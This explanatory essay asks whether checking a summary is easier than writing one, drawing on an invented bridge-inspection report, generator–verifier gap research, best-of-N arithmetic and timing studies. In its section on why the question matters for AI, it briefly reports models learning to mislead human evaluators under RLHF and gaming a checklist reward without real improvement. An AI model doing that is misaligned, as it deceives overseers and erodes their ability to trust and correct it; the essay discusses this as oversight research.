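# Why checking a summary is nearly as hard as writing one

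## What does checking a summary involve, and why would one expect it to be easy?

A summary is a short text that gives its reader the main content of a longer one. Checking a summary means deciding whether a reader can rely on it in place of the longer text. Large language models (AI programs that produce text) now summarize almost any document on request, and many methods for supervising AI systems assume that judging an answer is easier than producing one. This assumption is clearly right for a sudoku but much less clearly right for a summary, because a person who judges a summary properly has to know what the longer text contains, and that knowledge is most of what the writer needed too.

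Take an invented case. Engineers inspect a road bridge and write a report of 40 paragraphs and 4,000 words. In paragraph 6 they record that the north bearing, one of the supports on which the deck rests, passed its load test. In paragraph 18 they recommend banning lorries from the bridge. In paragraph 31 they withdraw the bearing's result, because the gauge was faulty. Someone then condenses the report into five sentences and 100 words:

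> Engineers inspected the bridge's deck, piers, bearings and drainage over four days in May. The deck surface has shallow cracks near the east kerb, which the engineers recommend sealing before winter. The north bearing passed its load test. Mud has blocked two of the six drains, and standing water has begun to rust the downstream railings. The engineers recommend clearing the drains this year, repainting the railings next year and inspecting the whole bridge again in three years. They estimate that all the work will cost £60,000.

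The engineers' report is the *source*, meaning the text that someone summarizes. A *claim* is one statement in a summary that can be true or false of the source. The five sentences above contain eleven claims, if each recommendation counts separately, and ten of them are accurate. A summary is *faithful* if the source, taken as a whole, supports every claim in it. It is *complete* if it has no *omissions*, which are points in the source that its reader needs and the summary leaves out. The bridge summary is not faithful, because the bearing did not pass any test that the engineers still stand by. It is also incomplete for the council that runs the road, because it leaves out the lorry ban, though a contractor bidding to paint the railings would not need that point.

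Researchers who collect ratings of summaries make much the same distinction between the two faults. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) has raters judge faithfulness by whether every claim is accurate, and give full marks for informativeness only when a summary omits nothing that would change the reader's understanding. The annotation rules in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) are more explicit, and count a sentence as consistent with its source even if it omits some or all of the specific details. A rater following these rules would not lower the bridge summary's faithfulness score for omitting the lorry ban.

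Completeness can also be a matter of degree. FineSurE, an automatic scoring method described in *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026), uses a language model to work out what share of the source's key facts a reader could recover from the summary. This measure is more forgiving than the definition above. If the bridge report contained ten key facts and the summary left out only the lorry ban, the summary would score 90 per cent.

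### Three jobs for a checker

The *generator* is the person or model that writes a summary or other answer, and the *checker* is the person or model that judges it. Papers also call the checker a verifier, validator or discriminator. To establish that a summary is faithful and complete, a checker has to find support in the source for each claim, make sure nothing elsewhere in the source invalidates it, and determine whether the summary omits anything the reader needs.

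A checker can do one of these jobs on the bridge summary without doing the others. Looking up the load test leads to paragraph 6, where the matching wording supports the claim. Only a checker who also reads paragraph 31 learns that the result was withdrawn. The bearing claim is a *non-local error*, meaning that it matches one passage of the source but another passage makes it false or misleading. It makes more sense to count this against faithfulness than as an omission, even though the summary leaves out the withdrawal, because the reader comes away believing something false. The summary also never mentions lorries, so a checker who works through it claim by claim has no reason to turn to paragraph 18, which contains the lorry ban.

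A *critique* is a statement that names one specific flaw in an answer, such as "The engineers withdraw the bearing result in paragraph 31." In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to write critiques of summaries. In one example, a summary said a story was set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the kingdom is in a video game.

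### Why people expect checking to be easy

Sudoku is the usual example of a problem whose solution is easier to check than to find. A solver has to fill a grid of 81 cells by trying candidates against several constraints at once, and may hit many dead ends. Checking the finished grid only requires confirming that it keeps the printed clues and that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. These 27 short checks take the same time however long the puzzle took to solve.

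The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* uses student housing as an example. Four hundred students want rooms, but there are only a hundred places, and the dean has a list of pairs who must not both get one. If a colleague proposes a hundred names, a clerk can check them by looking up each of the 4,950 pairs on the dean's list. Finding such a hundred from scratch seems hopeless because there are so many ways to choose them.

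Computer scientists write P for the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP for the problems whose solutions, once someone proposes them, a computer can check quickly. Nobody has proved whether the two classes are the same, though most computer scientists expect that they are not. (In late November 2026 Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had published proofs about a close relative of the question, which leaves the question itself open.)

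This theory does not show that checking is easier than doing in general. In its official statement of the P versus NP problem, the Clay Mathematics Institute (2022) defines NP by the existence of a fast checking procedure, which excludes any problem whose solutions are slow to check. Even a proof that P and NP differ would therefore show only that some problems with quickly checked solutions are hard to solve. It would not show whether summaries are quick to check.

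Still, the general version influences how people think about supervising AI. Saunders and colleagues draw on the comparison with P and NP when they argue that a model could identify its own mistakes, because recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them. Jan Leike, a co-author of the paper, presents the idea as a general principle in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. His example is a code base written by a language model. He grants that people would struggle to evaluate all of it, but if a second model points to a possible bug, a person can judge whether that bug is real far more easily than find it unaided. Someone checking a whole summary without a critique has a harder task, closer to evaluating the whole code base. Saunders and colleagues also list among the limitations of their work that evaluation is not always easier than generation. They give the example of how to solve climate change,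 where judging an answer raises economic questions that require predicting the effects of climate change.

### Accuracy and effort

Researchers speak of a *generator–verifier gap* when someone is better at judging answers than at producing good ones, or can judge them with less effort. Treating these two advantages as the same causes much confusion.

In the accuracy sense, the gap is about how often the judge is right. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers "Is Paris the capital of France?" more accurately than "What is the capital of France?" It sorts such gaps into factual ones, like this, computational ones, which it traces to P and NP, and aesthetic ones, where a model prefers better writing than it can produce. Checking a summary fits none of these neatly, because the checker has the source at hand and doesn't have to remember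 the facts, and there is no vast space of wrong answers to search. The accuracy gap also appears in mathematics, where *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that three models judged the steps of their own solutions correctly more often than they wrote correct steps.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) turn the accuracy sense into a formula. Let G be the average quality of a single answer from a model, as scored by a stronger outside judge. Let V(N) be the average quality of the answer the model picks from N of its own attempts. The model has a gap if V(N) − G > 0 for some N. In a *best-of-N* measurement like this one, a checker picks the answer it prefers from N that a generator produces, and the gain over a single answer measures the checker's skill.

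That inequality does not include time. In the accompanying experiment, the model chose a story by comparing every pair, which takes 28 comparisons for eight stories. A model could satisfy the inequality by a wide margin and still use far more computation to choose a story than to write one.

The effort sense concerns how much work checking takes. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, observes that people tend to expect checking and doing to take roughly equal effort, because they assume the checker must retrace the steps, but that checking sometimes takes far less. His example is that finding the two 1000-digit primes that multiply to a given product is practically impossible, while checking a proposed pair takes a split second. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) describes the opposite case among scientists who use AI in their research. A model can produce a literature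 review within moments, but a researcher may have to read the original sources to establish that it is reliable, which takes time even when the review is sound.

Now suppose an engineer who didn't write the bridge summary checks it. She reads all 40 paragraphs, catches the faults about the bearing and the lorries, and would probably catch most faults of this sort in a hundred other summaries. She is more accurate than the writer was, but if the writer needed twenty minutes to read the source, she needs about twenty minutes too. Her colleague glances at paragraph 6 and approves the summary in two minutes, but misses both faults. A claim that checking summaries is "easier" could mean that the checker is more accurate than the writer or that she needs less time, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

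### Why the question matters for AI

Developers train language models partly by having a person or another model score their answers, then making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the scorer works like the colleague who stopped at paragraph 6, the bridge summary gets a good mark, and so do other summaries with the same defects. Over many rounds, the model gets no penalty for ignoring a correction that comes late in a document. Saunders and colleagues warn that a model might learn to give systematically flawed answers that look good to its evaluators if they do not check carefully.

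There is some evidence that this happens. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), researchers trained models to answer questions and write programs, using either an imperfect reward or one that rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed every test. The imperfect reward led to much larger rises in how often people approved answers and how often they approved wrong ones. The researchers conclude that the model had learned to exploit human weaknesses. Neither task was summarization, so the result applies to summaries only by analogy, though a hurried evaluator can miss at least as much when checking a summary of a long document.

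Model judges have a similar problem. When Motwani and colleagues trained a small model to write fiction against a fixed checklist that a model judge applied, its reward climbed almost to the maximum. Its win rate against the untrained version, according to a separate judge, showed no consistent improvement. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) goes further, with the claim that human raters and model judges alike fail under enough training pressure, and asks three things of a checker: it should be sound, it should cost far less than generating an answer, and it should hold up when a generator trains against it. The first two correspond to accuracy and effort. (The paper calls the lack of such checkers outside formal domains the "verification gap", which is a different thing from the generator–verifier gap.)

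### Where summaries might fall

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei sorts tasks by how long they take to check compared with how long they take to do. Some are much quicker to check, such as solving a sudoku or building a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years but which any layperson can quickly try out. Others take about as long either way, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, where the checker often has to do the sum again, or writing data-processing code, where the checker has to follow someone else's program. Some tasks take longer to check. It is easy to propose that everyone eat only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether this does people any good. Wei adds that fact-checking every statement in an essay might take longer than writing it.

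As the Instagram example shows, the difficulty of a check depends on what it is supposed to rule out. A layperson can click through the site to learn whether it works, but not whether it leaks passwords. Similarly, someone can read the 100 words of the bridge summary and see that they are clear and sensible, but not whether they are reliable. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues that inspecting the surface of scientific work cannot settle whether it is reliable, because plausibility is exactly what generation produces.

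If the check has to cover all three jobs, summaries seem to belong with the tasks that take about as long to check as to do. Wei does not discuss summaries. His closest example seems to be fact-checking an essay, but an essay can contain statements about anything, and the fact-checker may have to hunt for evidence. Everything that bears on the bridge summary lies within 4,000 words, so checking it should not take much longer than writing it did. It probably can't take much less time either, if the checker has to go back over what the writer read. This matters for training if Wei's "verifier's law" is right, because the law holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei thinks it helps if people agree on what a good solution is and if a check takes a few seconds. A thorough check of the bridge summary takes longer than that, and people may not agree on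 what a good summary is. Grouping summaries with these tasks is provisional, because it rests so far on an argument and no measurements, and because Wei points out that people can make some tasks easier to check by preparing an answer key or a set of tests in advance.

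## How much better are models at judging summaries than at writing them?

A model's raw scores for judging and writing summaries aren't directly comparable. Suppose a model writes good summaries 60 per cent of the time and judges them correctly 70 per cent of the time. A checker that called every one of those summaries good would already be right 60 per cent of the time, without reading any of them. A best-of-N measurement, in which the checker picks one of N summaries, avoids this problem because if the checker approves everything, its pick is no better on average than a single summary.

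### How best-of-N works

Suppose a model writes a good summary of the bridge report, meaning faithful and complete, 60 per cent of the time. It writes two summaries independently, and a checker keeps one of them. Both are good in 36 per cent of pairs (0.6 × 0.6), and both are bad in 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4). The remaining 48 per cent are mixed, with one good summary and one bad one, and the checker's choice matters only in these pairs.

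A perfect checker picks the good summary from every mixed pair, so it ends up with a good summary 84 per cent of the time (36 + 48), 24 points more than the writer alone. A checker that picks the good one in 70 per cent of mixed pairs ends up with a good summary about 70 per cent of the time (36 + 0.7 × 48 = 69.6), a gain of about 10 points. A checker that flips a coin gets 60 per cent, the same as the writer alone.

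Let p be the share of the writer's summaries that are good, and let a be the share of pairs with one good and one bad summary in which the checker picks the good one. When the checker chooses between two summaries, the chance of ending up with a good one is p² + 2p(1 − p)a, so the gain over a single summary is p(1 − p)(2a − 1). This gain is V(N) − G in Motwani and colleagues' formula, with N = 2.

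By this formula, even a poor judge can have a positive gap. The gain is above zero whenever a is above one half, so a checker that chooses correctly in only 55 per cent of mixed pairs has a gap of 2.4 points. The gain also depends on the writer, through p, so a small gain can have more than one cause.

More drafts help a perfect checker a great deal. If 40 per cent of drafts are bad, a perfect checker with four drafts finds a good summary 97 per cent of the time, because all four are bad in only 0.4⁴ of cases. A flawed checker may not benefit as much. For example, it might prefer a summary that crisply states that the north bearing passed, even when a more awkward summary correctly says that the engineers later withdrew that result. The crisp statement may not appear in two drafts, but it probably will in eight, and the checker will then pick the wrong summary.

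### OpenAI's measurement in 2022

Saunders and colleagues used this method on summaries of one topic within a passage, typically something like a story's setting. The passages were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, mostly news, and the summaries were at most a paragraph long. The researchers fine-tuned five models of different capability to both write and judge summaries. They scored each summary by asking the model whether there were any critiques of it and taking the probability the model gave to "yes". The model wrote two summaries, and the researchers kept the one with the lower score.

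They preferred this to a simple count of correct verdicts because a checker that looks at summaries of many different passages can do well just by recognizing which questions are hard. That knowledge doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

People then rated each chosen summary from 1 to 7, said whether it was perfect, or compared it with an ordinary summary from the same model. The comparison gives a win rate, which is 50 per cent for the writer alone and at most 1 − 1/(2N), or 75 per cent when N is 2. This maximum makes sense if the ordinary summary is one of the two drafts. A perfect checker would then keep that draft half the time, which counts as half a win, and win outright the other half.

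In practice the ceiling is lower, because raters call some pairs ties. If summaries are either good or bad, the win rate equals one half plus half the gain in accuracy. The perfect checker in the worked example gains 24 points, so its win rate would be only 62 per cent. The checker that is right in 70 per cent of mixed pairs would have a win rate of about 55 per cent. A fairly competent checker can therefore have a win rate only a few points above 50 per cent.

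Saunders and colleagues found that models of every size were better at judging summaries than at writing them, except where a model could not do the task at all. The gap may have grown slightly with size. Choosing summaries by the model's own scores also worked better than having the model write a critique of each summary and asking a person how severe the flaw was. The researchers took this as a sign that models detect flaws that they do not put into words.

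Another explanation they offer is that a model might recognize the style of particular writers in its training data and guess that their summaries attract more criticism. It could then choose the better summary without comparing any claim with the passage. It is unclear how much of the gain came from such cues, but they would not help with the bridge summary, whose style gives no clue to its quality.

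These models were similar to GPT-3 and were fine-tuned on human examples, without the reinforcement learning that has since become standard. Only a little over 30 per cent of summaries from the best models had nothing that raters could criticize, so a good checker had plenty of room to help. With p at 0.3, a perfect checker choosing between two drafts would have gained 21 points.

### What human judges do to the measurement

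Every figure from the summary experiment depends on people's opinions of the summaries, and people miss flaws. Saunders and colleagues had some workers write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw, and unaided checkers found that flaw 27 per cent of the time. People presumably do better on ordinary flaws, but the figure helps in working out how missed flaws affect a measured gap.

The writer in the earlier example produces a good summary 60 per cent of the time. Suppose raters approve every good summary but notice only 27 per cent of the bad ones, at random. They approve 89 per cent of the writer's summaries, and 96 per cent if a perfect checker first chooses from each pair. The checker raises the share of good summaries by 24 points, but the approval rate rises by only 6.5 points, or 27 per cent of the true gain. The raters' misses make the checker look much weaker than it is and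 a mediocre writer look like a good one.

That calculation assumes that raters miss flaws at random. Saunders and colleagues worry more about raters all missing the same kind of flaw. This worry is justified because the models learned to judge from people's labels. Suppose one draft of the bridge summary says that the bearing passed, and another correctly says that the engineers withdrew the result but gives the wrong year for repainting the railings. Raters who check each claim against the nearest matching passage will catch the wrong year and miss the bearing error. A model trained on their labels will choose the draft with the bearing error, and the raters will agree with its choice. The experiment would then record a gain even though the checker had made the summaries worse.

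The researchers also ran the experiment on four tasks whose answers a program can check: adding six-digit numbers, satisfying a logical formula, sorting words alphabetically, and answering multiple-choice questions about a passage. The gap between writing and judging was positive there too. So human error can't be the only cause of a positive gap, although none of these tasks requires deciding whether a text has left something out.

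Another remedy is to build summaries with known faults. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (Ri, Deas and McKeown, 2025) did this for summaries of what the political left or right thinks about a topic. Annotators marked the key points in 50 source articles, and the researchers assembled 370 summaries from those points, mixing in points that the source contradicted or that belonged to the other side. They therefore knew how much each summary covered and what share of its content was legitimate, without anyone judging it afterwards.

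They then tested how often an automatic checker picked the better of two summaries, which is close to the quantity a in the formula above. A small language model prompted to rate coverage chose correctly in 74 per cent of pairs. When prompted to rate faithfulness, it chose correctly in 54 per cent, with a margin of error of nine points, so it may have been no better than guessing. Its faithfulness ratings did correlate with the true scores, so part of the problem may be that a coarse scale leaves many pairs tied. AlignScore, a model built to test whether one text supports another, reached 77 per cent on faithfulness. In the worked example, a checker with 74 per cent accuracy would raise the writer from 60 to about 72, and one with 54 per cent accuracy would raise it to about 62.

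### Measurements since 2025

Ri and colleagues also come closest to repeating the 2022 summary experiment with newer models. Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, wrote nine summaries of each input. Qwen 2.5, with 14 billion parameters, rated each summary for coverage and faithfulness and picked the best. Annotators then compared the chosen summaries with their sources point by point. Coverage rose from 0.347 for a single summary to 0.410 for the one chosen from nine, and faithfulness rose from 0.642 to 0.673.

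These gains are real but modest for nine attempts. The average summary left out 2.9 key points after selection, down from 3.1. There are two reasons to be careful about concluding from them that models judge summaries better than they write them. The checker was a larger model than the writer, so some of the gain may come from using a better model. Also, humans scored only the summaries that each method finally produced, not the eight drafts the checker rejected, so we can't tell how much a perfect checker would have gained. If all nine drafts missed the same points, even a perfect checker could have done little.

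Checking also took more reading than writing did. The checker rated each of nine summaries twice and received the source articles each time, eighteen times in all, while the writer needed them nine times.

*MAMM-Refine* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well stronger models choose between summaries written by other systems. It used summaries of interviews and council meetings that people had already annotated sentence by sentence, and selected cases where only one of five systems had written a faithful summary. Each model saw that summary beside an unfaithful one. GPT-4o picked the faithful summary 73.1 per cent of the time for the interviews and 62.5 per cent for the meetings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 84.6 and 78.1 per cent of the time.

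A checker with these success rates would lift the 60 per cent writer to between 66 and 77 per cent, while a perfect checker would lift it to 84. These estimates are rough, because different systems wrote the summaries, and two drafts from the same model may be more alike and so harder to tell apart. The results also seem to rest on only a few dozen cases per set (73.1 per cent is 19 out of 26), and they are inconsistent. When GPT-4o had to reject two unfaithful summaries instead of one, its score on the interviews fell to 38.5 per cent, barely above the 33 per cent expected from guessing, while its score on the meetings rose slightly.

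Wan and colleagues report another contrast that I find more telling about where the difficulty lies.

When Claude was told which sentences people had marked as unfaithful, its critique named the same error as the human annotator's in 98.5 per cent of cases. When models first had to find the unfaithful sentences themselves, the figure fell to 68.3 per cent, mostly because they had judged the unfaithful sentence to be faithful. Explaining an error once someone points to the sentence seems easier for models than noticing it.

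Other studies also find weaknesses in model judges. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025), a model judge gave every summarizing system between 4.96 and 4.99 out of 5 for faithfulness, so its scores were almost no help in choosing between them. People gave GPT-5 4.42 and the most concise of the other methods 3.98. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) tested judges on short highlights from hotel descriptions and reviews, and found that some models marked too many errors and others too few. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) reports, citing earlier studies, that model judges can compete with human ones but still miss a large portion of the errors.

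### Evidence that a model can learn from its own judgments

The best recent evidence that models judge summaries better than they write them comes from training. If a model's judgments contain information that its first drafts do not use, training it on those judgments should improve the drafts. Hu, Koppula and colleagues (2025) tested this at Apple in *Learning from Self Critique and Refinement for Faithful LLM Summarization*, using Qwen 2.5, a small open model with 7 billion parameters.

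The model wrote several one-sentence summaries of each of 10,000 documents. It then split each summary into single facts, judged whether the document supported each one, and rewrote any summary that contained an unsupported fact. For each document, the researchers trained the model to prefer its rewrite of the least faulty flawed draft over the most faulty draft. No person or stronger model provided any of the judgments.

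MiniCheck, an automatic measure of how well a source supports a text, rose from 0.701 to 0.761 on one set of news articles, from 0.715 to 0.806 on another, and from 0.437 to 0.523 on chat conversations. Relevance ratings held steady or improved a little, so the model does not seem to have become more faithful by leaving out important content. A cruder version, in which the model gave only a yes-or-no verdict on the whole summary, raised the scores less, to 0.748, 0.803 and 0.498.

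This is hard to explain unless the model could tell better summaries from worse ones to some degree. But the result doesn't show how much better the model is at judging summaries than at writing them, because the gain came from both judging and rewriting, and all of the scores were automatic. The summaries were also only one sentence long. Splitting a sentence into facts and testing each one may catch an invented detail, but it doesn't prompt the model to look for what the sentence leaves out.

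### When gaps open and close

Results on factual recall suggest that the gap between a model's ability to recognize something and its ability to produce it changes with training. Davidson and colleagues taught invented facts to eight open models from four families and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognize a fact before they could produce it, so a gap opened after a little exposure. With more exposure, production usually caught up and the gap closed, though it never closed in one small model. Training on unrelated facts then reopened the gap, because the models' ability to produce the facts declined faster than their ability to recognize them.

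GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same pattern. They did well on both skills for share index prices, which many web pages record, but never did so for lottery numbers. Basketball scores fell in between. For games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, but accepted a correct score 80 per cent of the time and rejected a wrong one 88 per cent of the time. Making the models reason for longer did not close the gap.

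When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new one, the models produced the new answer but kept confirming the old one too, so they were worse at judging answers than at writing them. The engineers' report also contains a statement and its later replacement, and a checker that confirms whatever it has seen stated would accept both. However, a summary's checker doesn't rely on recall, and these experiments did not test whether models make the same mistake with a document in front of them.

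Some researchers use "gap" to mean inconsistency between a model's answers and its judgements of them. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measures how closely a model's confidence when producing an answer tracks its confidence when judging that answer. One small model completed "Olives are a kind of" with "fruit", then answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit. Training raised the correlation between the two kinds of confidence from 0.76 to 0.94 on questions of this type, but the chance that the model rated a true statement above a false one fell from 97.0 to 93.5 per cent. This gap can shrink while the model gets worse at judging, so these figures are not comparable with best-of-N gains.

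### Two explanations for a small gap

A small best-of-N gain could mean that the checker is weak. It could also mean that the writer is already so good that a checker has few bad drafts to reject. The formula for two drafts shows how easily these look alike:

| Writer's summaries that are good | Mixed pairs in which the checker picks the good one | Good after best-of-two | Gain | Share of the possible gain |
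|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 4.8 points | 20% |
| 95% | 100% | 99.8% | 4.8 points | 100% |
| 5% | 100% | 9.8% | 4.8 points | 100% |

The gain is the same in all three rows. A checker barely better than chance achieves it with a mediocre writer, while a perfect checker achieves it with either an excellent writer or a very poor one, whose two drafts are nearly always both bad. Dividing the gain by the gain a perfect checker would achieve with the same writer distinguishes the weak checker from the perfect one, but this requires reliable scores for the rejected drafts too.

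For summaries, the evidence favours the explanation that models are weak at checking over the explanation that writing is easy, at least on faithfulness. In one study, people rated GPT-5's summaries 4.42 out of 5, while the model judge found almost nothing wrong with any system, so it missed some differences. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* describes the remaining errors in model-written summaries as subtle, such as altered quantities, reversed causes and events in the wrong order, while current detection methods catch coarser errors such as a swapped name. As models get better at writing summaries, the remaining flaws may also be the hardest to detect, in which case both explanations are true.

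One exception is summaries of scientific tables, for which *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* reports AlignScore values of 98 to 100 per cent for every method. Either the models have nearly mastered that task or the scorer misses the remaining errors, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

A brief search found no study that measures how well current models write and check summaries on the same scale, though it may have missed one. Published results cover the two skills separately. Some report how often people approve of a newer model's summaries, and others report how often an older model picks the faithful summary from a pair that other systems wrote. These results can't be combined to estimate the gap, because the writers, the documents and the definitions of a good summary all differ. A proper test would have one model write several summaries of each source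 and choose among them. It would use sources with known traps, like the bearing result that the engineers withdraw 25 paragraphs later, and it would score every draft, including the ones the model rejected.

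## Why must the checker read almost as much as the writer?

Even a checker who makes no mistakes may spend as long on a summary as its writer did, because both have to read the source. The checker saves time only if comparing the summary with the source is quicker than writing the summary, and when the source is long, that saving is small compared with the time spent reading.

Suppose it takes 17 minutes to read the 4,000-word bridge report, 7 to write a 100-word summary, and 5 to compare the summary's five sentences with the report. Both the writer and the checker have to read the report, so the writer would spend 24 minutes and the checker 22, or 92 per cent as long. Even if the checker could compare the two texts instantly, reading the report would still take 17 minutes, or 71 per cent of the writer's time.

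The checker can't skip to the paragraphs that matter, because she doesn't know which they are until she has read them.

### Replacing the assumptions with measurements

For *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) hired freelancers to check summaries of science fiction stories one clause at a time. The stories averaged about 5,200 words, and the median time per clause was 41 seconds. At that pace, comparing the bridge summary's eleven claims with the source would take about 8 minutes. When the researchers asked five of the freelancers how they worked, almost all said they had to read the whole source first. One had tried skimming and found it easier to read everything.

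The best figures for reading and composing speed come from *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization* (Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues, 2022). Its 72 participants, all with experience in writing, journalism or communication, read an average of 358 words a minute in an online test. At that speed the bridge report takes about 11 minutes to read, though a reader one standard deviation slower would need 20. Each participant then summarized ten documents of roughly 230 words in an average of 34 minutes, or 3.4 minutes per document. Reading accounts for about 40 seconds of that, which leaves 2.7 minutes for writing the summary. If the summaries averaged about 24 words, as Krishna and colleagues report for the news collection that Lai and colleagues used, writing 100 words would take about 11 minutes.

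That last estimate is rough because it combines people who wrote from scratch with people who edited a summary they were given. Still, with these figures the writer of the bridge summary spends 22 minutes and the checker spends 19, or 86 per cent of the writer's time.

The ratio depends heavily on the length of the source. For a 100-word summary, it works out as follows:

| Length of the source | Checker's time as a share of the writer's (assumed times) | Checker's time as a share of the writer's (times from the two studies) |
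|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 78% | 76% |
| 1,000 words | 82% | 78% |
| 4,000 words | 92% | 86% |
| 7,500 words | 95% | 91% |
| 40,000 words | 99% | 98% |

The length of the summary matters too. In one collection of government reports that Krishna and colleagues list, the average source has 7,551 words and the average summary 547. If composing time and comparing time both grow in proportion to the summary's length, the ratio for such a report falls to about 80 per cent. The effort of checking comes closest to that of writing when a short summary covers a very long source, which is also when people most want a summary.

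These figures probably understate how long checking takes. The 41 seconds cover faithfulness only, and the researchers had planted the errors in that experiment by changing a name or adding a negation. Krishna and colleagues also note that annotators had to search the source thoroughly before they could confidently mark a claim as wrong. If the checker of the bridge summary spent just three more minutes looking for omissions, she would lose her whole time advantage.

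Lai and colleagues also came close to comparing the two tasks directly. Some participants wrote summaries from scratch, while others corrected one written by a model or a person. Correcting a model's summary saved no significant amount of time on either news articles or Reddit posts, even though the documents were short enough to read quickly, which is when starting from a finished summary should save the most time. There was a trend towards a saving on news, and with only twelve people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a real one. Correcting the Reddit users' own summaries took significantly longer than writing new ones. Those summaries were poor, and many added details that were not in the posts.

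The experiment suggests that a bad summary can take more of its reader's time than it saves. It doesn't show that judging a summary takes as long as writing one, because correcting is more work than judging, and some participants ignored the summary they received and wrote their own.

The checker's share can also exceed 100 per cent, because a writer can skip reading that the checker has to do. Someone who skims the opening of the bridge report and writes 100 plausible words might finish in 7 minutes, but the checker would still need 22. Wei cites Brandolini's law, a saying that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. Checking a summary takes less, about three times the writer's effort, because all the evidence is in one document.

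### The same sum for a model

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Assume four tokens for every three words, and assume that a token the model writes costs five times as much as one it reads. The bridge report is then about 5,300 tokens and the summary about 130. Reading the report and writing the summary costs as much as reading 5,950 tokens (5,300 + 5 × 130). A checker that reads both texts and writes a ten-token verdict costs as much as reading 5,480 tokens (5,300 + 130 + 5 × 10), which is again 92 per cent of the writer's cost.

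That is the cheapest check, and perhaps not a good one. If the checker writes 50 tokens of reasoning about each of the eleven claims, its cost rises to 8,180, or 137 per cent of the writer's. If it judges each claim separately and receives the whole report each time, checking costs about ten times as much as writing. A writer that reasons at length before writing would also cost more, so these ratios depend on how the developer sets up both jobs.

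### The writer needs only one good summary

Checking is slow because of the reading, but that doesn't explain why the rest of the checker's work can be harder than the writer's. The number of acceptable answers helps explain this.

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) treat each question as having a set of correct answers. Generating an answer means producing any member of that set, while verifying one means deciding whether that particular answer belongs to it.

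If there is only one correct answer, anyone who can generate it can also verify a candidate by working out the answer and comparing the two. Verifying is then no harder than generating, apart from the comparison. Generating can be much harder than verifying, though, because someone who can only verify might have to try an enormous number of candidates before finding the right one.

When there are many correct answers, generating one gets easier. If someone draws candidates at random and verifies each one, the expected number of draws is the number of possible answers divided by the number of correct ones, which falls as the correct set grows. Chandak and colleagues compare this to throwing a dart at a board. A bigger board is easier to hit, but it can still be difficult to say exactly where its edge is. The checker also can no longer verify an answer by matching it against their own, because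 a different answer may be just as good.

Their example is the task of producing two networks that differ in structure. This is trivial, since two networks with different numbers of links will do. But if someone else supplies two networks with equally many links, deciding whether they differ can be difficult. (Chandak and colleagues call this problem NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, which nobody has proved. Nobody has found a method that is always fast either.)

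They also give a counterexample. Infinitely many numbers are odd, yet anyone can check whether a number is odd by looking at its last digit. So a large set of correct answers makes checking harder only when it is difficult to tell which answers belong to the set.

The set of good summaries is large, and its boundary is unclear. If the five sentences of a good bridge summary could come in any order and each had ten equally good wordings, there would be 12 million good summaries. The random-draw argument doesn't apply literally, since there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ ways to string together 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, and nearly all are gibberish. The argument depends instead on the share of good summaries among those a competent writer would produce. If 60 per cent of a writer's drafts are good, the writer needs fewer than two on average to get a good one.

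The line between faithful and unfaithful statements is blurred partly because of how faithfulness is defined. Krishna and colleagues' checkers had to accept a statement if the source stated it directly, "heavily implied" it or logically entailed it, and people can disagree about what a text heavily implies. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) found a summary that said a resolution had passed with unanimous support, when the source recorded only that "the ayes have it". Another summary called a disease rare, though the source never mentioned how common it was. People had marked both sentences as faithful.

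The writer of a summary can leave out claims they are unsure of, but the checker has to judge whatever claims the summary makes. Someone who summarizes the bridge report and isn't sure whether the engineers consider the deck to be in fair condition can just mention the shallow cracks. If another writer has claimed that the deck is in fair condition, the checker has to decide whether the cracks and the other findings justify "fair".

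Peyrichou (2026), in *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry*, makes a similar point about formal grammars, the sets of rules that define which strings of symbols belong to a language. A program that generates strings can choose which to produce, while one that recognizes them must handle any string it is given. But he rejects the idea that generating is always easier, because a generator under tight constraints can face a problem as hard as the recognizer's or harder. His paper is a survey without experiments and supports the case about summaries only by analogy.

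The freedom to choose what to include helps a writer more with faithfulness than with completeness. If the summary has to be complete as well as faithful, the writer can't drop every point it is unsure of. A writer who can't tell whether the bearing result still stands can avoid a false claim by leaving the bearing out, but the council needs to know about it.

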